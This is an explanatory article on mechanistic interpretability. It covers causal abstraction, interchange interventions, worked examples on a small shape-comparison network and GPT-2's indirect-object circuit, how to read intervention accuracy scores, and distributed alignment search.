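# Explaining neural networks as causal mechanisms, and whether this needs simple structure

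## What it means for a network to implement a causal model

A neural network takes in a list of numbers (such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, or codes that stand for words) and turns it into a second list, then a third, and so on until the last list gives the output. Each list is a layer, and each number in it belongs to a unit, or neuron. In the simplest kind of network, a unit multiplies every number in the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum. A common function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The numbers a network computes between its input and output are called its activations. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by starting them at random values and adjusting them slightly, over many examples, until the outputs are right.

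Engineers therefore build systems that perform tasks by methods nobody wrote down. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to recover these methods from a network's internal workings. Researchers usually describe them as causal mechanisms, which are small sets of variables that influence one another. An experimenter can change one variable at a time and check whether the predicted consequence follows. For example, a network might receive two pairs of shapes and have to decide whether the relation within the first pair (same or different) also holds within the second. Psychologists have long used this task to test abstract thinking in infants and animals. The network might check each pair and compare the two results, or it might reach the same answers by a very different method. The claim that it compares two results is a claim about its weights and activations,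 and it needs to be specified carefully.

### Causal models and interventions

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the values of other variables. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses an obvious causal model of the shape task as its running example. To keep the model small, suppose there are only two shapes, 0 and 1. Four input variables, A₁ to A₄, hold the shapes. B₁ is 1 if A₁ and A₂ are equal and 0 otherwise, and B₂ is defined the same way for A₃ and A₄. C, the answer, is 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal and 0 otherwise. Running the model means setting the inputs and then computing the B variables and C. With the input (1,1,0,1), the first two shapes match and the last two don't, so B₁ = 1, B₂ = 0 and C = 0.

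An intervention fixes a variable to a chosen value, regardless of what its own rule would have given, and lets the rest of the computation run. If we fix B₂ to 1 while the input is still (1,1,0,1), C changes from 0 to 1. A₃ and A₄ no longer affect C, because they could only affect it through B₂. In an ordinary run, B₂ never indicates a match when A₃ and A₄ differ, which is why the intervention is informative about how the variables are connected.

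Inputs and outputs alone would not have distinguished a circuit that compares A₁ with A₂ and A₃ with A₄ from one that compares A₁ with A₃ and A₂ with A₄. With only two shapes, C equals 1 exactly when the four inputs contain an even number of ones, so both circuits give the same answers on all sixteen inputs, even though their intermediate variables mean different things. Intervening on those variables distinguishes the circuits even in this case. With a third shape, their outputs can also differ. For triangle, square, triangle, pentagon, both pairs in the first circuit differ, so its answer is "same relation". In the second circuit, one pair matches and the other does not, so its answer is "different relation".

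Researchers in this field rely mostly on interchange interventions. The experimenter runs the model on one input, the source, and records the value of some variable, then runs it on a different input, the base, with that variable fixed to the recorded value. The model computes everything else in the base run by its usual rules. The method is appealing because the inserted value is always one that the system really produces on some input, so nobody has to guess a sensible value.

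### The trace, and why it does not settle the matter

A neural network already fits the definition of a causal model. Each activation is a variable, and the weights and the ReLU function give the rule for computing it. Anyone who has the weights can write out the trace, the complete step-by-step record of the computation on a given input. They can also change any activation, recompute everything downstream of it, and so answer exactly any question of the form "what would the output have been if this number had been different?"

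In that sense the causal explanation of every network already exists. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) begin *Causal Abstraction* by acknowledging that researchers know all the low-level causal facts about a deep learning model, in terms of vectors, weights and activation functions, but that these facts give people no grasp of the principles at work. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this a paradox. Natural scientists usually struggle with noisy instruments and crude interventions, while interpretability researchers have exact measurements, perfectly repeatable experiments and unlimited power to intervene, yet still do not understand the system.

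Another causal model, at the opposite extreme, is also true of any network and just as unhelpful. It has two variables, the input and the output, and a single rule, which is whatever function the network computes. The interesting candidates lie between these two. In 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished an information-processing system's computational level (what it computes and why), algorithmic level (which steps and representations it uses) and implementation level (how a physical substrate carries out the steps). Ayonrinde and Jaburi put the matrix multiplications at the implementation level, where there is essentially nothing left to discover, and look for explanations at the other two.

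So every network has a causal mechanism, with perhaps billions of variables. The substantive question is whether a much smaller causal model, the high-level model, is also true of the network. A correct high-level model leaves out some of the trace's detail but does not conflict with it.

The claim that smaller explanations are better needs an argument. Ayonrinde and Jaburi tie understanding to compression: someone who understands a body of observations can regenerate or extend it from something much shorter. They add that shortness is not enough, since it is not obvious that a zip file in general gives anyone more understanding than the original document. They also hope that whatever matters in a capable network has an explanation people can follow. They call this conjecture explanatory optimism and do not defend it.

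### Three things "simple" can mean

People who call a mechanism simple may have any of three properties in mind, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

People who say the explanation needs simple structure may mean that the high-level model is a short algorithm, with few variables and brief rules. The equality circuit is an example, since it needs three comparisons however many shapes there are. A lookup table for the same task needs a row for each possible input, so it has 81 rows for three shapes and 10,000 for ten.

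They may instead mean that a variable has a linear encoding: the network stores it along a direction, or in a flat subspace, of the activations. This is a fact about where the variable sits and has no bearing on how many variables there are. Geiger and colleagues give a miniature example in *Causal Abstraction*. Two binary inputs x₁ and x₂ feed two units, and the network's answer is 1 if both inputs are 1. The units do not hold x₁ and x₂ separately. They hold the pair as seen from axes tilted by 20 degrees:

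y₁ = 0.94x₁ + 0.34x₂  and  y₂ = −0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂.

Each unit mixes both inputs, so an experimenter who overwrites y₁ changes what the layer encodes about both x₁ and x₂. But the layer still contains x₁, which equals 0.94y₁ − 0.34y₂ (up to the rounding of the coefficients). It lies along a direction at an angle to the units' axes, and rotating the axes back by 20 degrees gives each input its own unit.

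The last possibility is an algebraic regularity, where the task or the weights obey a known mathematical structure. A standard example is addition on a clock face. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, every shift of the hands can be undone by another shift, and two shifts in a row equal a single shift. Mathematicians call a structure with these properties a group, and a researcher can draw on the many known results about groups before examining the network's internals.

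These three do not always occur together. In 2024, Róbert Csordás and co-workers trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols, and found that the networks encoded each symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's order of magnitude. Geiger and colleagues cite this "onion" arrangement as a clear case of a non-linear encoding, yet the algorithm, "remember which symbol stood where", is very short. A network could also give every row of an enormous lookup table its own direction, which would be a linear encoding of a very long algorithm. And a network trained on clock arithmetic may memorise the addition table instead of using the task's group structure.

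### When a small model is true of a large one

The language of variables, rules and interventions comes from structural causal models, which Judea Pearl, Peter Spirtes and others developed as a general tool for reasoning about cause and effect. Scientists often describe one system at two levels of detail, such as molecules and weather, which raises the question of when the coarser causal model is a legitimate simplification of the finer one. In 2017, Paul Rubenstein and co-workers proposed a general criterion called exact transformation. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern then defined a stricter special case, constructive abstraction, in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2019). Atticus Geiger and colleagues trace the underlying idea back at least to work by Herbert Simon and Albert Ando in 1961. Geiger and several co-authors applied constructive abstraction to neural networks in papers of 2020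 and 2021, using interchange interventions as the experimental tool. By 2020, Jesse Vig and co-workers were also using these interventions to measure how much of an effect passes through a given part of a network.

Call the network L, for low-level, and the proposed explanation H, for high-level. An exact transformation needs two translations. One of them, τ, turns a complete state of the network (all its activations) into a complete state of the small model. The other, ω, turns interventions on the network into interventions on the small model. H is an exact transformation of L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

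τ(Run(L under i)) = Run(H under ω(i)).

We can get from an intervention to a state of the small model in two ways. On the left, we intervene on the network, let it run, and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention first and then run the small model. Both must give the same state for every covered intervention. If they do, the two models agree about what happens and about what would happen under each of those interventions.

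The definition allows τ to use activations from all over the network to compute a single high-level variable. Constructive abstraction restricts this. The experimenter divides the network's variables into non-overlapping groups, one for each high-level variable, and ignores any variables that are left over. Each group has a map from its activations to the values of its high-level variable. Together, these maps determine τ and ω, and therefore whether the equation above holds.

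Geiger and colleagues prove in *Causal Abstraction* that a constructive abstraction simplifies a network in only three ways: it ignores some variables, merges others into groups, and treats some values of a group as equivalent. In their philosophical paper, Geiger and colleagues hold that a network implements a computation exactly when the computation is a constructive abstraction of the network, provided one may first re-describe the activations (for example, by turning the axes by 20 degrees). How much re-description to permit is contentious.

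### A network small enough to check by hand

Geiger and colleagues build a network for the shape task whose weights one can follow with a pencil. It has thirteen variables: four inputs x₁ to x₄, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The first hidden layer computes differences within each pair:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃).

At most one of h₁ and h₂ can be above zero, and their sum is the size of the difference, |x₁ − x₂|. Call this p, and call the corresponding quantity for the second pair, |x₃ − x₄|, q. A pair matches when its difference is zero. The second hidden layer takes the sums h₁ + h₂ and h₃ + h₄ and computes four numbers from them: ReLU(p − q), ReLU(q − p), p and q. The output unit adds the first two of these, whose sum is |p − q|, and subtracts 0.99 times each of the others:

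output = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99(p + q)).

An output of zero means the two relations are the same, and a positive output means they are different. With inputs of 0 and 1, there are four cases. If both pairs match, p = q = 0 and the output is 0. If both differ, p = q = 1, the sum inside the brackets is −1.98, and ReLU turns it into 0. If exactly one pair differs, the output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01.

The last two output weights must be negative. At least one copy of the paper in circulation gives them as +0.99, but then the input (1,0,1,0), where both pairs differ, would produce 1.98 and the wrong answer. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues print a formula for a larger version of the network, with a minus sign in both places.

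The subtraction is needed only for inputs other than 0 and 1, since |p − q| alone gives the right answer in all four cases with 0 and 1. Suppose both pairs differ, one by 0.5 and the other by 2. Then |p − q| is 1.5, which would wrongly count as "not same". Subtracting 0.99 × 2.5 brings the total below zero, which gives the correct answer. The factor has to be a little under 1 so that the total stays positive when only one pair differs. With 0.99, one hundredth of the difference remains.

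Each input xᵢ corresponds to Aᵢ in the equality circuit. The group {h₁, h₂} corresponds to B₁, which is 1 if the two activations are equal and 0 otherwise. The group {h₃, h₄} corresponds to B₂ in the same way, and the output unit corresponds to C, which is 1 when the output is zero. The four units of the second hidden layer correspond to nothing in the circuit and are left out. In total, the matching reduces thirteen variables to seven. It also merges the states (1,0) and (0,1) of the first group into one state, "different", so B₁ does not show which of the two inputs was larger.

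### One interchange intervention

Let the base be (1,1,0,0), where both pairs match and the output is 0. Let the source be (1,0,0,1), where both pairs differ, so the output is also 0. The experiment is to run the network on the base while fixing h₁ and h₂ to the values they take on the source.

| Run | h₁, h₂ | h₃, h₄ | Second hidden layer | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1,1,0,0) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 (same) |
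| Source (1,0,0,1) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 (same) |
| Base with h₁, h₂ from the source | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 (not same) |

In the equality circuit, the matching intervention sets B₁ to 0, its value on the source input, and leaves B₂ at 1. Because B₁ and B₂ now differ, C = 0, meaning "not same", and the network also outputs "not same". Neither input produces this output on its own, so the intervention cannot merely have copied the source's output.

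One agreeing case proves little, but a short argument shows that the others agree too in this network. The units h₁ and h₂ feed the second hidden layer through identical weights, so they affect everything downstream only through their sum. For any input, that sum is 0 or 1. The same is true of h₃ and h₄. Every interchange intervention on these groups therefore produces one of the four cases above, and in all four the output agrees with the circuit. For the larger version, which has three shapes and codes each as two random numbers, Geiger and colleagues supply code that checks every case by brute force. It has to cover 81 inputs, 6,561 combinations of a base with one source, and 531,441 combinations of a base with two.

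Other matchings fail. B₁ can't be matched to h₁ alone, because inputs that begin (0,0) and inputs that begin (0,1) all give h₁ = 0, though the first pair matches in the former and differs in the latter. The third unit of the second hidden layer does track the first pair's relation, since its activation, p, is 0 whenever the pair matches and 1 whenever it differs. But if we fix that unit to 1 in the base run and leave the rest of its layer alone, the layer's activations are (0,0,1,0). The sum inside the output's ReLU is then −0.99, and the output stays at 0, "same", whereas the circuit with B₁ set to 0 gives "not same". The unit carries the right information and has some influence on the output, but most of B₁'s influence runs through neighbouring units.

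Even with the successful matching, the circuit accurately describes only the states that the network can reach by running on some input, or by interchange interventions among such runs. An experimenter could force the network into other states. Suppose we fix h₁ and h₂ both to 1. They are equal, so by the rule above B₁ should be 1, "match". But p is now 2, and with a matching second pair the output is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, "not same", so the circuit and the network disagree. No input can produce this state, since x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ are never both positive. Geiger and colleagues note that constructive abstraction concerns only interventions constrained by what actually happens in the network on its inputs. *Causal Abstraction* builds this restriction into the matching by leaving the maps for intermediate groups undefined at values that no input produces.

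This example is easy because the algorithm is short, the sum h₁ + h₂ is a linear reading of the first pair's relation, and with two shapes the task reduces to checking whether the number of ones is even. The designers also gave each pair's comparison its own units, which training by gradient descent does not do. When Geiger and co-workers trained a network on the shape task, they found no grouping of its hidden units that matched the circuit. They found a match only after learning a rotation of a hidden layer's activations.

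## Testing a proposed mechanism by intervening on a trained network

Nobody plans which units of a trained network will hold which variable, so researchers have to guess where a variable might be and then test whether the network uses what they found there.

### Why reading information out is not enough

The easiest evidence to gather comes from a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from a layer's activations. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a probe that tells positive from negative text with 92% accuracy. This result shows that sentiment can be decoded from the layer, but not that the network computes sentiment there or that anything downstream depends on it.

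A probe can find a property that the network doesn't use. Suppose we add a fifth unit to the second hidden layer of the shape network, have it compute p (the size of the difference within the first pair), and set its outgoing weight to zero. A probe can now read from that unit, without error, whether the first pair matches, but deleting the unit would not change any output. In trained networks, this usually happens because a property the network ignores is correlated with one it uses. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) suggests that such problems with probes pushed the field towards interventions.

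### Ablation, patching and paths

An intervention experiment compares two runs on the same input x. In one, a component z takes its natural value, and in the other the experimenter fixes it to some value z′. If m measures the output (say, how strongly the network prefers the right answer), the effect that passes through z is

m(x) − m(x with z fixed to z′).

The result depends on the choice of z′. Ablation uses a value chosen to remove the component's contribution. Zero ablation sets z to zero, but zero is arbitrary, and later components may rely on z's usual level as a constant. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) found that zero ablation gave noisy results and used mean ablation instead, which replaces z with its average over a reference set of inputs. The average keeps only what is constant across the set. Resample ablation replaces z with its value on a single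 other input. This is an interchange intervention without a high-level model to predict the outcome.

Activation patching applies the same operation to a clean prompt and a corrupted one that differs in the detail that matters. If we copy a component's corrupted activation into the clean run and performance drops sharply, the component was necessary on that prompt. If we copy its clean activation into the corrupted run and this restores the right answer, the component was sufficient. When two parts of a network each compute the answer and the output layer can use either, each part is sufficient but neither is necessary. If the output layer needs both, each is necessary but neither is sufficient.

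Researchers use the same operations to test a circuit, meaning a subset of a network's components and connections that supposedly produces a given behaviour. They can run the corrupted prompt and restore the circuit's activations, or run the clean prompt and corrupt everything outside the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that these tests differ because, in the first, clean information can leak from the circuit's components into connections outside the circuit. Corrupting every outside connection prevents this.

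Path patching is more selective. The experimenter records a component's activation on a second input and inserts it only along chosen paths, such as the direct route from one component to another, while everything off those paths keeps its original value. The receiving component and everything after it then recompute as usual. This separates a component's direct influence on a target from its influence through other components.

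Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and co-workers proposed in 2022, tests a whole hypothesis at once. The hypothesis assigns a variable to each relevant part of the network. The experimenter replaces each part's activations with those from a randomly chosen input on which that variable has the same value. Parts that are irrelevant under the hypothesis get activations from any input. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before. In the shape network, we could take an input that begins (1,0) and insert h₁ and h₂ from one that begins (0,1). The two values differ within each pair, so the output should stay the same, and it does, because h₁ + h₂ is 1 either way. The full method treats every path from input to output separately, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. Miller and colleagues note that this often makes the method intractable.

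### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

The best-known circuit in a language model comes from Wang and colleagues' study of GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. The model splits text into tokens (roughly, words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each one. Each of its twelve layers has twelve attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens' lists into later tokens' lists. The model uses the last token's list to compute a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

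The task is to predict the next name in a text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is the indirect object, Mary. Across 100,000 sentences of this kind, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the difference averaged 3.56. A short algorithm could solve the task by finding the names, dropping the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains.

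Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with path patching, taking corrupted activations from sentences with three unrelated names. They found three heads near the end of the model that directly raise the correct name's score. These Name Mover Heads attend to Mary and copy the name. When the researchers simulated full attention to a name, that name was among the top five predictions over 95% of the time for these heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two Negative Name Mover Heads lower the correct name's score.

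Patching the paths that control the Name Movers' attention revealed four S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject), which shift that attention away from John and so towards Mary. The S-Inhibition Heads depend on other heads that detect the repetition of John. Duplicate Token Heads attend from the second John to the first, and Induction Heads produce a similar result using the output of Previous Token Heads. The Duplicate Token and Induction Heads mainly pass on a position rather than a name. Altering the position signal in these heads produced at least 88% of the drop that came from patching the S-Inhibition Heads, whereas changing the name and keeping the position produced less than 8%.

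When the researchers ablated all three Name Movers, the logit difference unexpectedly fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. They added eight of these Backup Name Mover Heads to the circuit, bringing it to 26 heads. Because of such self-repair, a small effect from ablating a component doesn't prove that the component does nothing in the intact network.

Partly for this reason, they judged the circuit by three criteria. The model's average logit difference is F(M), and F(C) is the same average when everything outside the circuit C is mean-ablated.

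- Faithfulness: F(C) should be close to F(M). The gap was 0.46, so the circuit reached 87% of the model's performance.
- Completeness: the circuit should contain everything the model uses. Remove any set K of the circuit's heads from both the circuit and the model, and F(C without K) should stay close to F(M without K). If the model has a second route that the circuit lacks, the model will keep working when the circuit fails.
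- Minimality: for each head there should be some set K such that, once K is gone, removing that head as well makes a clear difference. Every head passed, though for some the difference was as small as 1% of the original logit difference.

The circuit fell short on completeness. It looked complete when the researchers removed random sets or whole classes of heads, but a search for the worst set found gaps of up to 3.09, almost the model's entire logit difference. Judged on faithfulness alone, a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads would have looked better than the full one, with a gap of only 0.1, but random removals were enough to show that it was incomplete.

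The explanation predicts that repeating Mary as well will cause more errors, since the model is supposed to find the answer by detecting the repeated name. With an extra sentence about Mary, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time, against 0.4% when the extra sentence was about John. Wang and colleagues concede that one could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit. They also left the model's other main component, the MLP (a small feedforward network within each layer), largely unexamined, although the model can't do the task when all MLPs after the first layer are ablated.

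### What later tests did to the circuit

Wang and colleagues described the circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues retested it with other kinds of ablation, they found that its faithfulness score was highly sensitive to seemingly harmless details. They list six choices that such an experiment involves, and no two of the seven published studies they compared made all six the same way.

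They conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. For example, the original study took its averages over sentences with three different names because one name always occurs twice in the task's own sentences. Averages over the task's sentences would have preserved the information that a name was repeated, so the circuit would not have had to compute part of the algorithm's second step itself.

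Whether a mechanism counts as small also depends on how much of the behaviour we want it to reproduce. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares a model with standard training and one with adversarial training (training on inputs altered to mislead it), and counts how many connections a circuit for this task needs. In the standard model, the circuit needed 1,000 connections to reach 85% faithfulness, 4,000 to reach 90% and 16,000 to reach 95%. In the adversarially trained model, it needed 1,000 for both 85% and 90%, and 2,000 for 95%.

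Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, ran corrupted prompts and restored the clean-run activations of only a few heads. Restoring three Name Movers recovered 96.4% of the clean behaviour, and restoring a circuit of 13 heads recovered 97.2%. The Name Movers write the name more or less straight to the output, so their clean activations already contain the result of everything computed upstream. Restoring them is therefore enough to recover most of the behaviour, but the three-head circuit doesn't explain how the model chose Mary.

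### How to read interchange intervention accuracy

A full high-level model predicts a particular output for every interchange intervention, so a researcher can test those predictions as well as check whether the network still performs well. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interventions after which the network gives the predicted output.

Suppose an experimenter tries 1,000 pairs of base and source, and the predicted output differs from the base output in 500 of them. An intervention that does nothing is right about the other 500 (provided the network solves the task), so it scores 50%. An IIA of 90% covers 40 of the 50 points between that floor and a perfect score, which is four fifths. In general, the share covered is

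(IIA − floor) / (1 − floor).

If the output should change in only 100 of the 1,000 pairs, the floor is 90% and the same IIA is worth nothing.

A wrong explanation can also score well above its floor. In the shape network, suppose B₁ is matched to h₁ alone. Swapping only h₁ across all combinations of base and source with shapes 0 and 1 gives an IIA of 11/16, or about 69%. The floor is 50%, because base and source disagree about the first pair half the time. Splitting the IIA by case is more informative. The output is right in half of the cases where it should change, and in seven eighths of those where it should stay the same.

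### Testing the tests

IIA also compares only outputs, so it can miss errors in intermediate variables. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, examined how much such weaknesses matter. They assembled ten simulated systems with undisputed high-level explanations, including a gas, a predator–prey population, the 6502 microprocessor and a transformer whose weights came from a compiler. They also made false explanations for each system and tested whether more than thirty scores could distinguish the true from the false. A score passed if it assigned an error of at most 0.10 to a true explanation and at least 0.15 to a false one. Scores based on matching outputs, information content or sensitivity to inputs were unreliable, while those based on causal abstraction did best.

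They then built six small cases in which the false explanation either fits ordinary observations perfectly or fails only under particular interventions, and ran each case 100 times. IIA separated true explanations from false ones in two of the six cases, while their own score, the Causal Abstraction Error (CAE), did so in all six. CAE is the average disagreement between the results of sampled interventions on the high-level model and matching interventions on the low-level system. Some trials also replace the parts that the explanation leaves out with noise. Without that step, CAE missed two cases. About 30 interventions were enough for most systems, but catching an explanation that fails on only a fraction p of inputs takes on the order of 1/p interventions.

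The same team designed both the six cases and the score that passes them all, so cases designed by other people would be a harder test. The noise step is also stricter than constructive abstraction. The equality circuit leaves out the shape network's second hidden layer, and adding noise to that layer would scramble the output. CAE, as the team describes it, would therefore penalise an explanation that is true of the network by the earlier definition. An explanation can omit a part because it is irrelevant or because it is an intermediate step that needn't be mentioned, and the noise step penalises both kinds of omission.

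Even a sound score is an estimate from a limited number of runs. Asiaee treats IIA and patching scores as averages over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions, and asks how far the measured average may be from the true one. For n independent trials fixed in advance, a standard bound says that with probability 1 − δ the error is at most

√(log(2/δ) / 2n).

With 1,000 pairs and 95% confidence, the bound is about 4 percentage points either way. But experimenters rarely fix the number of pairs in advance. They watch the results come in, stop when the result looks good, and search for failures, and the bound doesn't cover any of that.

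Asiaee corrects for early stopping with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with the stated probability, all contain the true value, however often the experimenter checks. To correct for deliberately searching for failures, Asiaee reweights the results. If the experimenter draws a suspicious intervention three times as often as the stated distribution would, each such result counts a third as much. A fixed share of the draws comes from the stated distribution, which keeps the weights from growing too large.

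In one experiment, Asiaee compared a digit-recognising network with simplified versions that kept 256 of the 512 units in one hidden layer. The best version agreed with the original in 99% of trials when each retained unit had a 10% chance of being swapped. A confidence sequence that adapts to the variance of the results needed 64 trials to certify at least 90% agreement, while a cruder one needed 1,141. When the chance of a swap rose to 50%, the same version agreed only 69% of the time. Mild swaps presumably change few predictions, which raises the baseline level of agreement. A fidelity figure therefore means little unless its author says how the interventions were drawn. Searching for failures slowed certification in this experiment, from 64 trials to 131, and Asiaee is clear that a certified figure may still be the wrong one to care about.

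### A common benchmark

Because researchers make these choices differently, it is hard to tell whether a new method is an improvement. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), tests methods on the same tasks, models and pairs of prompts. The tasks are identifying indirect objects, doing two-digit arithmetic, and answering simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. Most of the models are ordinary language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, but the team trained one to contain a known circuit.

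One track of the benchmark is about finding circuits. With m(C) for the logit difference that a circuit produces and m(∅) for that of the model with everything ablated, faithfulness is

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(full model) − m(∅)).

Mueller and colleagues measure f for circuits with between 0.1% and 100% of the connections, which avoids choosing one size arbitrarily. They report both the area under the curve and the area between the curve and the line f = 1. A circuit that omits components like the Negative Name Movers can perform better than the full model, which improves the first score and worsens the second. The first score is more useful for learning what helps performance, and the second for learning what the model does.

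The other track is about locating the variables of a high-level model. The best method was distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a rotation of the activations from interchange interventions. Sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as a small number of active features without using labels, did no better than the raw neurons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that in a later competition on the same benchmark, combining several methods helped to find circuits, and non-linear methods were substantially better at locating variables. This may be because some variables aren't encoded linearly, or because more flexible methods can fit any data more easily. The competition scores don't show which explanation is right.

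### Which claims the experiments support

Joshi and colleagues use Judea Pearl's three-rung hierarchy of causal questions to match claims to evidence. The first rung is association (does A go along with B?), the second is intervention (does changing A change B?), and the third is the counterfactual (in this particular case, would B have been different if A had been different?). Evidence from one rung doesn't by itself support a claim on a higher one.

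They place probes and the features of sparse autoencoders on the first rung, and ablation, activation patching and interchange interventions on the second. A successful patch is therefore evidence that changing the component changes the answer on similar prompts, but not that the component is the mechanism, since other components might do the same job. They place claims of necessity and uniqueness on the third rung, and argue that ordinary patching can't establish them because a counterfactual also requires a model of what stays fixed. Their coding scheme puts causal scrubbing on the third rung, but elsewhere they cite it among second-rung methods.

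The line between the upper two rungs, intervention and counterfactuals, is less clear for neural networks than for most things scientists study. A patient who took a drug can't go back and not take it, but an experimenter can rerun a network on the same input with one activation changed and everything else recomputed exactly. Patching therefore seems to answer the counterfactual question for claims about the network's own activations on one input. That answer doesn't justify treating an average over many prompts as true of each one, or moving from a claim about activations to a claim about a concept such as honesty.

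Joshi and colleagues also measured how often published claims go beyond the evidence. Of 185 claims in 50 papers, 53.5% could be read as belonging to a higher rung than the method reached, typically because the paper described a patching result using the word "encodes" or the phrase "the circuit". Language models coded the claims, with only moderate agreement between them. The figure falls to 47% if phrases that may be only convention are not counted as overstatements. These figures measure wording, so an overstated finding may still be correct.

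## Choosing how a variable may be encoded in the activations

Before searching a trained network for a variable, a researcher has to decide what kind of place in a layer could hold it. The search will find only variables stored in that kind of place.

Researchers specify how a variable may be encoded by choosing a class of alignment maps. An alignment map is an invertible function that turns a layer's activations into a new list of numbers of the same length. Researchers match some of these numbers to high-level variables, and the rest hold whatever the high-level model leaves out. Because the function is invertible, they can change a few of the new numbers, convert the list back into ordinary activations and run the rest of the network.

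### Four classes of map

The strictest choice is to allow no re-description of the activations, so a variable has to occupy a set of neurons. This assumes that each neuron serves only one variable. But connectionist researchers were already arguing in the 1980s that training tends to produce neurons that each help store several concepts.

A rotation turns the axes but keeps all distances and angles. Choosing rotations assumes that each variable lies in a flat subspace and that the subspaces of different variables are perpendicular.

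Invertible linear maps can also stretch and skew the axes, so two variables may lie along directions that meet at any angle. For example, suppose that a layer of two units stores u and v as

a₁ = u + 0.6v and a₂ = 0.8v.

The directions for u and v are about 53 degrees apart. If the base has u = v = 0 and the source has u = v = 1, copying a₁ from source to base gives (1.6, 0), which affects the rest of the network as u = 1.6 would, instead of u = 1. No rotation fixes this, because swapping a rotated coordinate measures and moves the activations along the same direction. The swap would have to measure them along a direction perpendicular to v's to copy only u, and move them along u's direction to leave v unchanged. These two directions differ because u's and v's directions are not perpendicular. The linear map that computes u = a₁ − 0.75a₂ and v = 1.25a₂ separates the two variables exactly.

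The most permissive class contains non-linear maps, which can also bend the activation space. Using this class requires almost no assumptions about how the network encodes its variables.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) traces the choice of rotations or invertible linear maps to the linear representation hypothesis, the conjecture that networks store concepts along directions in activation space. It also shows that even these restricted maps can pick out features the network doesn't use.

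### Distributed alignment search

There are infinitely many rotations of a layer, so nobody can try them all. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a rotation by gradient descent. The researcher chooses a layer, a high-level variable and a number k of coordinates, and starts from an arbitrary rotation R. The method then repeats these steps:

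1. Run the network on a base and a source input, and rotate both sets of activations with R.
2. Replace the first k rotated coordinates of the base with those of the source.
3. Undo the rotation, put the result back into the base run and compute the rest of the network.
4. Perform the matching interchange intervention on the high-level model and compare the two outputs.
5. Adjust R slightly so that the network's output moves towards the high-level model's prediction.

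The network's own weights stay fixed throughout. In symbols, the new activations are

R⁻¹(keep(R·h_base) + swap(R·h_source)),

where "swap" retains the first k coordinates and sets the others to zero, and "keep" does the reverse.

The small network with axes tilted by 20 degrees shows why the rotation matters. Suppose it adds its two units and outputs 1 if the total exceeds 1.8. Take the base input (1,0) and the source input (1,1), and intervene on x₂ by giving it the source's value. The high-level model now has the inputs (1,1) and predicts 1. In the network, the base gives activations (0.94, −0.34) and the source gives (1.28, 0.60). If we copy only the second unit from the source, the total is 0.94 + 0.60 = 1.54 and the network outputs 0. If we first undo the rotation, the activations become (1,0) and (1,1). Copying the second coordinate then gives (1,1), and reapplying the rotation gives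 (1.28, 0.60). The total is 1.88, so the network outputs 1, as the high-level model predicts.

For the shape task, Geiger and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers, representing each shape as a list of random numbers. The network solved the task perfectly, even for shapes that were not in its training data. They then looked for both comparisons, "first pair same" and "second pair same", in the first hidden layer, which has 16 neurons. A search over groups of neighbouring neurons reached an IIA of only 0.60, and the neuron-level matching closest to the learned rotation reached 0.73. DAS reached 1.00 with eight rotated coordinates for each variable. These scores are the best of three runs, measured on the pairs used to learn the rotation. In the third hidden layer, DAS reached at most 0.53, close to the 0.50 expected by chance, so the two comparisons were no longer separately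 available there.

The rotation did not succeed with every high-level model. When they looked for the identity of the first shape, the IIA never exceeded 0.55 in any layer. They also applied a second rotation within the "first pair same" subspace to test whether it merely held the shapes being compared. The IIA was about 0.51, so it did not.

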